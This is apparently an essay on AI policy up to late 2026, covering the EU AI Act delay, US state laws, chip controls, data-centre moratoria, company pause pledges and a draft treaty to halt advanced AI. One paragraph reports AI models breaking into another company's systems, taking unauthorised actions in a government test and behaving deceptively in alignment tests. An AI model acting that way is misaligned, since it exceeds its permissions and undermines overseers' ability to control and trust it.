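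Politicians justified the delay as a way to make the EU more competitive. In November 2024, after a report by Mario Draghi on Europe's weak growth, EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution". When national governments approved the delay in June 2026, the Cypriot minister speaking for them called it a step towards "a more competitive European Union", according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). High oil prices were not the original reason, because the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, three months before the Gulf war.

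The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the later deadline to practical delays. The technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late, and so were the national bodies that would check it. These delays would have been a good reason to move the deadline even if Europe had no rivals, but they don't explain why the EU made some duties permanently lighter.

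Critics worry most about systems that go on sale before the rules apply. The rules aren't retroactive, so a company that lawfully sells a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling the same model afterwards unless it significantly changes the design. Of these earlier systems, only those meant for public authorities must comply even if their design stays the same, and they have until August 2030. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act, as saying that hiring software launched before December 2027 might stay outside the law indefinitely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, said the delay encouraged companies to launch their riskiest products early.

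The original act had the same exemption, but the delay extends it to stand-alone products released over another 16 months. Companies rarely leave software unchanged for years, so how many of these products stay exempt for long depends on what regulators count as a significant change. If few changes count, drift could weaken the high-risk rules before they apply to anyone. In *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, Philipp Paech, a professor of financial law, compares AI with finance before 2008, when business practices became harder to undo with each year that regulators waited.

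The EU kept some limits that industry might have wanted removed. A company can decide for itself that a system in a high-risk field poses no significant risk, but it must list the system in a public database. The Commission proposed ending this requirement. Parliament and the national governments kept it, though AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* objects that companies will have to disclose less. *AI Omnibus*, by the civil liberties group ECNL, calls the package harmful deregulation but acknowledges that many of the worst proposals failed. By contrast, Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and leave Europe with excessive demands on high-risk systems.

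The package removed none of the outright prohibitions and added one, on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The addition followed a scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. The new prohibition took effect on 2 December 2026, with no exemption for systems already on the market. The European Parliament passed the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

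The same legislators therefore relaxed one part of the act and tightened another in a single vote. They may have treated the two parts differently because some harms are easier to see than others. A woman who finds a fake nude picture of herself knows what happened to her, while an applicant rejected by software usually has no idea. Visible harm also helped protect the Dutch limit on gas extraction in 2022.

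### Washington and the state laws

The United States has no comparable federal law, so states have passed their own. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by one vote, a tax and spending bill with a clause that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would hold American companies back in competition with China. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

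Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, led the effort to strike the ban on state AI laws. Her state has a law against using AI to imitate musicians' voices, and Nashville's music industry had a clear interest in keeping it. Many Republican governors also objected to losing the power to legislate. The vote is weaker evidence of senators' views on AI than its size suggests, since some of them wanted a national standard and objected only to banning state laws without replacing them.

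After an attempt to override state AI laws through the annual defence bill failed, President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025. In it, he told the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that kept them. An executive order can't cancel a state law, and about a week later New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans, after negotiating a narrower version with the legislature.

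Colorado backed down over its 2024 act, one of the first broad AI laws in the country. The act, which Trump's order singled out, required developers and users of AI to take care that their systems did not discriminate in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Legislators tried to amend it in 2025 and failed, but that August, in a special session called mainly to close a budget gap, they postponed its start date from February to 30 June 2026.

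The act never took effect. After a federal lawsuit challenged it, Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer while the state prepared a replacement, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. It drops the duty of care, the risk management programmes, the impact assessments and the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general (Ropes & Gray, 2026). Companies must still tell people when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gives the start date as 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays that too.

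Democrats held Colorado's governorship and both chambers throughout, so a change of government can't explain the state's retreat, and there was no economic slump. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both the original act and its replacement, told CBS News (2026) that his first attempt "was pretty aggressive." Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) connects the rewrite to wider worries about overregulation, citing the federal campaign against state laws and the EU's delay. The EU reached its deal only a week before Polis signed the replacement, so it can hardly have been a cause. Federal pressure, objections from companies and a governor who had never liked the act are more likely causes.

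### Chips for China

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China to slow a competitor it fears. In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration extended the licensing requirements to most of the world. The Trump administration announced the end of that rule on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply.

Towards China, policy has gone back and forth:

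- In April 2025 the government began to require licences for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay just within the earlier limits.
- In July it reversed course, and in August Nvidia agreed to hand over 15% of its revenue from these sales.
- In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25%.
- On 19 November 2026 a rule took effect that requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

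The November rule closed a gap in the older controls, which had weakened through drift because Chinese developers could rent time on chips in other countries instead of importing them. The rule seems likely to matter. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to rented chips abroad completely. In early December Congress was considering stricter controls in the defence bill.

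Both sides of the chip debate appeal to competition with China. Nvidia argues that a ban deprives American companies of income and pushes Chinese customers to build up their own chipmakers. Its opponents reply that the chips help China catch up in AI. An AI boom strengthens both arguments, because it raises both the forgone sales and the military value of the chips. The revenue share gives the government a new reason to grant licences, because it takes a quarter of the proceeds, much as Congress in 1933 stood to gain from legal liquor.

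### Two models withdrawn for 19 days

In June 2026 Trump signed an order for a voluntary system under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that companies now face licensing in practice.

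A government that had campaigned against AI regulation imposed one of the strictest limits on AI so far, without a new law. The limit rested on an agency's decision, so the same agency could lift it 19 days later, just as a British minister could lift the limit on fracking. It is hard to say whether economic cost influenced the agency's reversal. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing in November to release details of the testing system.

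### Data centres and electricity bills

An electricity shortage raises the cost of banning reactors, but it makes banning data centres more attractive because they use electricity. On 14 July 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year halt to state environmental permits for data centres that can draw 50 megawatts or more. She said the data centres threatened to "hike up utility bills", according to the Washington Examiner's *Hochul to sign one-year ban on data center construction* (2026). In May, developers were waiting to connect almost 12 gigawatts of data centres to the state's grid, according to the law firm Linklaters (2026). That is about a third of the state's record peak demand.

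Earlier in the year, Hochul had softened New York's targets for cutting greenhouse gases, also because of energy costs, as Izaguirre (2026) notes in *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*. She was running for re-election, and both decisions offered voters some relief.

New York's moratorium is fairly easy to keep because the largest data centres had mostly gone elsewhere, but it still affects some big projects. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) reports that a member of Hochul's staff told reporters it would probably apply to a $19.4 billion centre planned for Genesee County. The legislature had passed its own one-year pause in June, by 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, as Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reports. The bill's threshold, 20 megawatts,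 was lower than the order's. Hughes' *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (2026) reports that Hochul's office said the bill needed more work and that it was still awaiting her decision in September.

Local job losses stopped a similar moratorium in Maine. The legislature passed it earlier in 2026, but Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat like Hochul, vetoed it because it would have blocked a data centre in a town struggling after its mill closed. If unemployment rose across the country, many more governors would have to consider towns in that position.

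Counties have acted too. In July Montgomery County in Maryland approved an 18-month halt on new data-centre permits, a compromise between an existing six-month pause and a proposed two-year ban. Robert Atkinson, who lives in the county and heads a pro-technology think tank, sets out the opponents' case in *Time for an 18-Month Moratorium on Data Center Moratoriums* (2026). The halt stopped a $1.4 billion project whose developer had promised about $758 million in county taxes over 15 years, or about $50 million a year, a little under $50 per resident. The county had lost more jobs in 2025 than any other in Maryland, and the local electricians' union and the chamber of commerce both opposed the halt.

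Atkinson also denies that data centres have raised household bills. He writes that average American electricity prices have only kept pace with inflation since 2010, and that the leading developers have promised to pay for the extra power they need. But a national average can hide sharp local increases. Montgomery County belongs to the same regional grid as northern Illinois, where the price of keeping power stations available had risen about ninefold.

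The shared grid also creates a problem for the moratorium's supporters, because Montgomery County may forgo the taxes from data centres and still pay higher bills. Northern Virginia, just across the Potomac, has the country's largest cluster of data centres and is building more, all drawing on the same regional electricity market. The economist Allison Schrager argues in *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums* that control over technology at this level is largely an illusion, because another state will build what the first one refuses. That objection is weaker where residents mainly want to protect their water or keep an industrial site out of the neighbourhood, because a local ban can do either.

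On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count. Despite the promise of revenue, they went against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Water use and air pollution were also issues, so the results don't measure the effect of electricity prices alone. The votes also took place only where someone had organised a ballot, so they may not reflect opinion elsewhere.

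### Promises to pause

Companies have set their own limits. Anthropic was the first to publish a safety framework for advanced models, in September 2023. The framework defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require, and committed the company to pause development if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. Anthropic dropped the pause commitment on 24 February 2026.

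Most of the reasons Anthropic (2026) gave concerned the behaviour of others. It said that governments had come to care more about competitiveness than safety, and that some of the planned safeguards, such as protecting models from the best state-backed hackers, might be impossible for one company alone. It had also found that tests could not clearly show whether a model had passed a threshold. Semafor reports that one executive was blunter about the commercial pressure, saying it made no sense to make unilateral promises "if competitors are blazing ahead".

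The promise had been weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version of the policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", and that the second broadened the exception. Williams and Freund already doubted that the company would ever pause, and came to think it better to admit this than to leave in place a promise that nobody would honour. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and began to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. But according to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many close observers saw a broken commitment, and some concluded that such promises from AI companies are worthless.

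Within about six months, Anthropic did pause some training. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI then stopped some of its training for two weeks and Anthropic for several. Both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars, which seems a bad time to risk falling behind. In September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due out in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more deceptive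 and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

These decisions count against the view that competition makes any restraint impossible. But the companies gave up less than the old promise might have required. The training pauses lasted weeks and covered only part of each company's work, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Customers might also have rejected a model that deceived them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs predictable and verifiable limits, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

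In June, Anthropic called for a verifiable way for all leading developers to slow down or stop if AI systems begin to improve themselves faster than society can manage (The Irish Times, 2026). More than 1,100 employees of four large AI companies later asked the American government to help create one.

### Scoring a short record

| Limit | Main economic pressure | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
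| EU high-risk duties | Competitiveness | Delayed, partly weakened |
| EU prohibitions | Competitiveness | Kept, with one added |
| State AI laws in general | Fear of falling behind China | Kept in the Senate vote of 2025 |
| Colorado's 2024 act | Objections from companies | Repealed, with a narrower law in its place |
| Biden's worldwide chip rule | Lost sales | Repealed |
| Chip controls on China | Lost sales | Weakened in 2025, tightened in 2026 |
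| Withdrawal of two Anthropic models | Unclear | Lifted after 19 days |
| New York's data centre moratorium | Lost jobs and taxes | Kept so far |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Competitors | Repealed |

Governments loosened three of these limits before anyone had to obey them. The US withdrew Biden's chip rule two days before companies had to comply, the EU postponed its high-risk duties six days before they were due to apply, and Colorado replaced its act less than seven weeks before it was due to take effect. Anthropic likewise dropped a commitment to pause that it had never had to act on, while keeping the safeguards it was already running. A rule is easy to attack before it takes effect because companies can make large claims about what it will cost, nobody can yet point to a person it has helped, and firms that have not spent money on compliance lose nothing if it is dropped. The pattern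 may partly reflect cost rather than timing, though, because legislators tend to give the most expensive rules the longest lead time.

The nine rows are not independent tests, because the American government's hostility to regulation affected at least four of them, and politicians on both sides of the Atlantic cited the same race with China. The table also leaves out the many state AI laws that nobody tried to change, so it probably overstates how often limits on AI give way.

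Limits on AI have not yet been through a recession, which could weaken or strengthen them. Falling demand for electricity would remove the main argument for data centre moratoria, while more towns would want the construction jobs. But if voters blamed AI for their unemployment, they might demand new limits, as they did for banks after 2008. The limits so far have also not stopped any leading developer's work on more capable systems for more than a few weeks. They have cost the economy much less than a general halt would, so even the limits that survived are weak evidence of whether governments would keep a halt in place.

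The next clear test will come in New York when Hochul's order expires in July 2027. Its supporters will need a new decision from the governor or the legislature, whatever has happened to electricity bills and jobs by then.

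## Would a halt on advanced AI survive a crisis?

The limits that governments and companies have tried so far have barely slowed the development of more capable AI. A halt would stop it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that shows what a halt might involve. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose leaders expect superintelligence (AI much more capable than people at every mental task) to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with methods like today's. The researchers acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet.

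### What the draft treaty restricts

Developers train an AI model by running data through it and adjusting the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. The draft would ban training that takes more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. For training that takes between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the best available in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or about three times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models, including those trained with more operations than the limit, but developers could not use more than 10²³ operations to train them further.

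Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it to a declared facility under inspection. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, so a smaller hidden cluster would be of little use for exceeding it. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

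The draft also restricts research, because better methods would let developers build stronger models with the same compute. The restrictions cover work on training general-purpose models more efficiently and on making AI chips faster, but not work on particular uses such as drug discovery. Members could respond to violations anywhere in the world with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes on data centres.

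### Which parts have lasted elsewhere

| Part of the draft | Closest earlier case | What happened there |
|---|---|---|
| Both leading members must agree to loosen it | Austria's two-thirds rule for reopening the reactor question | The ban held |
| Members may not sell chips to outsiders | The Montreal Protocol's trade rule | Every UN member joined |
| A technical body grants exemptions | Critical uses of methyl bromide | Exemptions shrank to nothing |
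| Limits on research and know-how | Britain's ban on exporting textile machines | Workers and smugglers evaded it |
| Chips stay in working order | Taiwan's Maanshan plant | The owner applied to restart it within a year |

The treaty would have no end date, and loosening it would require the consent of an executive council initially made up of the United States and China. Scher and colleagues argue that this makes the agreement "resilient to short-term pressures". They are probably right about amendments, since a recession in one country would not be enough to get the treaty amended.

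The draft treaty is weaker on withdrawal, because either the United States or China could leave on 12 months' notice by declaring that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. The draft has no end date, but neither did the missile treaty with Russia that the United States left in 2019. The notice period would still help, because the average American recession since 1945 has lasted less than a year. A country that left would also have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, which would remove most of the reward for leaving, but nobody could easily make either country comply. The draft's commentary mentions switches that would let each country shut down the other's chips, but they aren't in the treaty text.

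*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) says that most proposals to limit AI plan for an eventual end, because a broad halt gives up AI's benefits as well as avoiding its risks. The draft's commentary suggests conditions for ending the limits, including a record of solving alignment problems over several years. California's ban on new nuclear reactors also depends on a condition, a national waste store, which has not been met in fifty years. But deciding whether researchers have solved alignment takes more judgement than checking whether a waste store exists, and a government in a deep recession would have a strong motive to decide that they had.

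People could keep using existing AI during a halt, and this would partly substitute for the more advanced systems. A halt might also gain organised beneficiaries, because companies with the best existing models could come to like a law that stops competitors from overtaking them. It would lack the kind of visible local harm that kept Groningen's gas in the ground, unless an AI accident had led to the halt.

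### Four crises

A halt on advanced AI would cost less if a crash in AI investment came first, because few companies could still afford the work it would forbid. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026), a paper from Vanderbilt University, reports that five American technology companies expect to invest about $700 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres and chips. Analysts at J.P. Morgan estimated that the industry would need $650 billion a year in revenue to justify its planned spending, while OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue of $17 billion in 2025. Their sales have since grown quickly, reaching a combined annual rate of $100 billion by July according to *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). If investors lose patience anyway, Ramzanali expects companies to stop building data centres, lay off workers and cut research.

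If the halt came before a crash, people would blame it for the crash. Share prices reflect hopes for future models, and a bust on the scale of the dot-com crash could destroy more than $20 trillion of American household wealth. People with retirement accounts might then join the AI companies in asking for repeal. Bankrupt data-centre owners would sell their chips just when inspectors needed to know where every cluster was. Ramzanali wants Congress to turn abandoned data centres into a public computing service and to keep funding AI research for public purposes. Public ownership would make inspection easier, but the government might want to use the idle machines.

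A general recession would be the most dangerous of the four crises if voters believed that better AI could end it. Evidence from 2026 suggests that this belief would rest more on promise than on experience. Ramzanali cites an estimate that AI-related investment accounted for over 90% of American growth in the first half of 2025. But the economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), estimates that building data centres has so far raised GDP by only about 0.3%, since most of the money buys imports. Including the stock market boom brings the gain to 0.6%. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

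On those figures, a halt would reduce output only slightly at first, apart from any damage from falling share prices. But Congress voted for beer in 1933 when brewers were promising six times as many jobs as legal beer had delivered by that June. AI companies could promise far more, up to the explosive growth that Erdil and Besiroglu examined. They could also promise faster results than an oil company opening a new field, because the chips would already be running.

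Large job losses blamed on AI would instead strengthen support for a halt. Scher and colleagues expect some people to support a halt for this reason even if they don't fear extinction, and suggest that governments could make a solution to unemployment a condition for lifting it. Trade unions would give the halt organised defenders, which most restrictions lack. So far the losses are small or disputed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement.

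A halt on training would not stop those job losses, because companies could continue to replace workers with existing models. Voters might conclude that the halt addressed the wrong problem and prefer limits on the use of AI at work, or taxes on the companies that profit from it. A government that paid unemployment benefits out of such taxes would have a financial reason to want the industry to grow.

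A power shortage would probably help a halt a little, as high electricity bills helped New York's data centre moratorium. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a leading developer working at full speed uses half its compute for research on stronger models, so shutting down the chips used for that research could save a lot of power. But the draft treaty lets owners switch those chips to serving customers, and electricity use might then hardly fall. Supporters who had promised lower bills would have to explain why bills were still high.

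These crises could overlap, since an investment crash would probably cause a recession. The crash would reduce pressure to lift a halt by making investors less willing to pay for new models, while the recession would increase it by making politicians more eager for growth. Whether the halt came before or after the crash would also matter. A government that adopted a halt after a crash would be giving up an industry that had just lost people money, but it might regret the choice once investors returned.

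### How a compute limit weakens without repeal

A fixed compute limit weakens over time because developers learn to do more with each operation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) placed 179 models and 38 tests on a common scale of ability and estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a result that needs 10²⁶ operations now would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. Seven months later, it would fit under the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴.

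Other estimates are lower. The draft's commentary uses threefold a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of two- to sixfold. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using public methods and data from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

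| Source of the estimate | Gain per year | Years until 10²⁴ operations do the work of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 2.6 |
| Scher and colleagues | 3-fold | 4.2 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 2-fold | 6.6 |
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.9-fold | 7.3 |

The lower rates are probably a better guide to a strict halt. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large models much more than small ones. A low limit would therefore make some of these improvements nearly useless. A halt would also end the large experiments that companies use to find new methods, and the research limits would forbid much of the remaining work.

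Without limits on research, inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters of chips. If the smallest cluster that needs monitoring shrank threefold each year, it would fall from 16 chips to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and say that monitoring them would be undesirable even if it worked.

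Evidence from inside a leading company suggests that drift has already weakened existing rules. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes that better algorithms dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. He reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some of the most capable in the world. Outsiders had usually guessed higher. A reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong points out that "most" leaves room for the very strongest models to have used more.

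Anthropic had supported 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute as a starting point for regulation in California. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, now says a rule based only on that figure can miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June the company has proposed 10²⁵ instead. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, lowering the threshold tenfold makes up for about fifteen months of progress.

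Under the draft treaty, the head of its technical body could lower the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it. Either government could therefore block a lower limit under the same rule that protects the treaty from being loosened. In a recession, a president afraid to leave the treaty could refuse to lower the limit, and few voters would notice. A halt seems more likely to fail this way than through open repeal.

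A limit on ability would drift less than a limit on compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested basing voluntary limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. A more efficient method lowers the loss, so it would bring a model closer to the limit rather than help it stay below. But Kaplan notes that loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Progress there could make models much stronger without bringing them closer to the limit.

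### How quickly work could restart

A halt on AI would leave nearly everything needed for a restart in place, unlike Germany's nuclear exit, in which workers are dismantling the reactors. Developers could store their best models for years without any loss and resume training from them. The chips would still be in their racks, running services for customers. But researchers would move to other jobs and fall out of practice.

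Scher and colleagues considered a treaty that would destroy AI chips and close the factories that make them. A country that wanted to resume AI development might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips so that people could continue to use existing AI, but they admit that this might leave others little time to react if a country broke the agreement. This tradeoff is hard to avoid because keeping the chips makes a halt cheap enough to survive a recession but also easy to end.

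Gan's model shows how this risk could grow during a pause. Two countries, one six months ahead of the other, agree to stop. At first, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader if it secretly resumed work, so the leader would have time to find out and respond. But both countries keep installing chips, and compute doubles every six months, so after two years the follower would need less than six months to catch up.

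The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. In Gan's main example, after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to the two countries. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, and if the cost doubles, the countries never agree to a pause. These numbers come from assumptions about a hypothetical race, so they are not forecasts. Still, both pauses are far shorter than the five-year pause in Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

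An economic crisis could move this deadline either way. A slump in chip orders would slow the growth of compute and leave more time to respond, while a budget gap might lead governments to employ fewer inspectors. The draft treaty would also allow the executive council to limit the growth of compute directly by capping chip production, though chipmakers would fight such a cap, especially in a recession.

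### Rivals abroad

A country that stopped alone would not gain much time. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might delay the most advanced work by about six months, until the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint pause by only those two countries might last a couple of years before another developer reached the same level. Critics therefore say that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) quotes this objection and uses game theory to answer it, concluding that under certain conditions a government would want a moratorium out of self-interest. In the extreme case, where whoever builds superintelligence first will lose control of it, a government would gain nothing by winning the race.

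A shared halt has to survive the politics of at least two countries. Suppose each government has a 3% chance of withdrawing in any year (an invented figure) and decides independently. A ban in one country would then have a 74% chance of lasting ten years, but a ban that needed both countries would have only a 54% chance. Fear that the other side will cheat could lower the odds further. If China were in a deep slump, American officials might expect it to cheat and prepare to do the same, even if the US economy were healthy.

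### How far the nuclear comparison goes

American nuclear power is the best precedent for a restriction that held back a major technology for decades. Regulators approved no new reactor for construction between 1978 and 2012, and the first of those approved in 2012 opened in 2023. No national law banned reactors, but safety rules made them slower and more expensive to build, and high interest rates and cheap fossil fuels further discouraged construction. The gap in approvals lasted through five recessions and several oil shocks, while the rest of the economy grew.

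Some people expect the same to happen to AI. They think heavy regulation could drive investors and talented researchers into other fields, which would slow progress in algorithms. They doubt that the work would move abroad, because only a few places have the skills, money and institutions to lead a new industry. They also reject the common claim that a long halt would need a worldwide police state.

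The comparison with nuclear power is weakest on substitutes. A power company that gave up on reactors could burn coal or gas and sell the same electricity. Existing AI models can replace better ones for some purposes, but not for tasks that only a better model can do. Reactors also take so long to build that repealing the restrictions would not have helped in any particular recession, whereas AI developers could start training a new model within weeks of a repeal.

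Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, many of them about weapons. They identify further differences:

- AI is software, which inspectors find much harder to detect than nuclear material.
- Private companies lead its development, while governments controlled early nuclear work.
- It changes faster than international institutions usually respond.
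- Nothing has yet created a shared view of the danger, as the bombing of Hiroshima did.
- Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies.

Chips are the closest counterpart to uranium because they are physical and come from a few suppliers, but they emit no radiation for detectors to find. Hatz argues that the nuclear record is useful even where the two technologies differ, because it contains warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed putting all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the proposal as a plan to preserve the American lead. The draft treaty avoids that mistake by giving China the same veto as the United States, but other countries might object that two powers would control everyone's access to AI.

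### What the two sides expect a crisis to change

Someone could accept much of the nuclear history and still expect AI's economic value to end a halt. Reactors make one product, while AI could do work in every industry, including research on better AI. The economic value lost to a halt might therefore grow each year, even if nobody could tell how much it was. Suleyman's argument that general-purpose technologies spread by default is strongest here, although Maas has shown how easily people overlook the technologies that societies gave up.

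Advocates of a halt reply that the danger is also exceptional. Scher and colleagues concede that bans are usually a poor way to handle dangerous technology, but think even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies this one. If most voters and leaders agreed, a recession should make little difference, since few people would accept that risk in return for lower unemployment. The halt's survival may thus depend more on belief in the danger than on the depth of the crisis. As with any successful ban, that belief could weaken after ten years without a disaster.

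A third group would rather make society better able to withstand harm from AI than try to stop its development. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), call this resilience the most neglected defence. It includes securing computer networks and preparing for epidemics. These measures don't forbid anything profitable, so a crisis would create less pressure to repeal them, though a finance ministry could still cut their budgets. Scher and colleagues object that some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may always be much cheaper than defending against them, and that attackers may get the new tools first even where defenders eventually win.

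Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also argue that the effects of AI depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. If they are right, a halt would do less economic damage in its early years than its opponents fear, because most companies would still be learning to use the models they already had.
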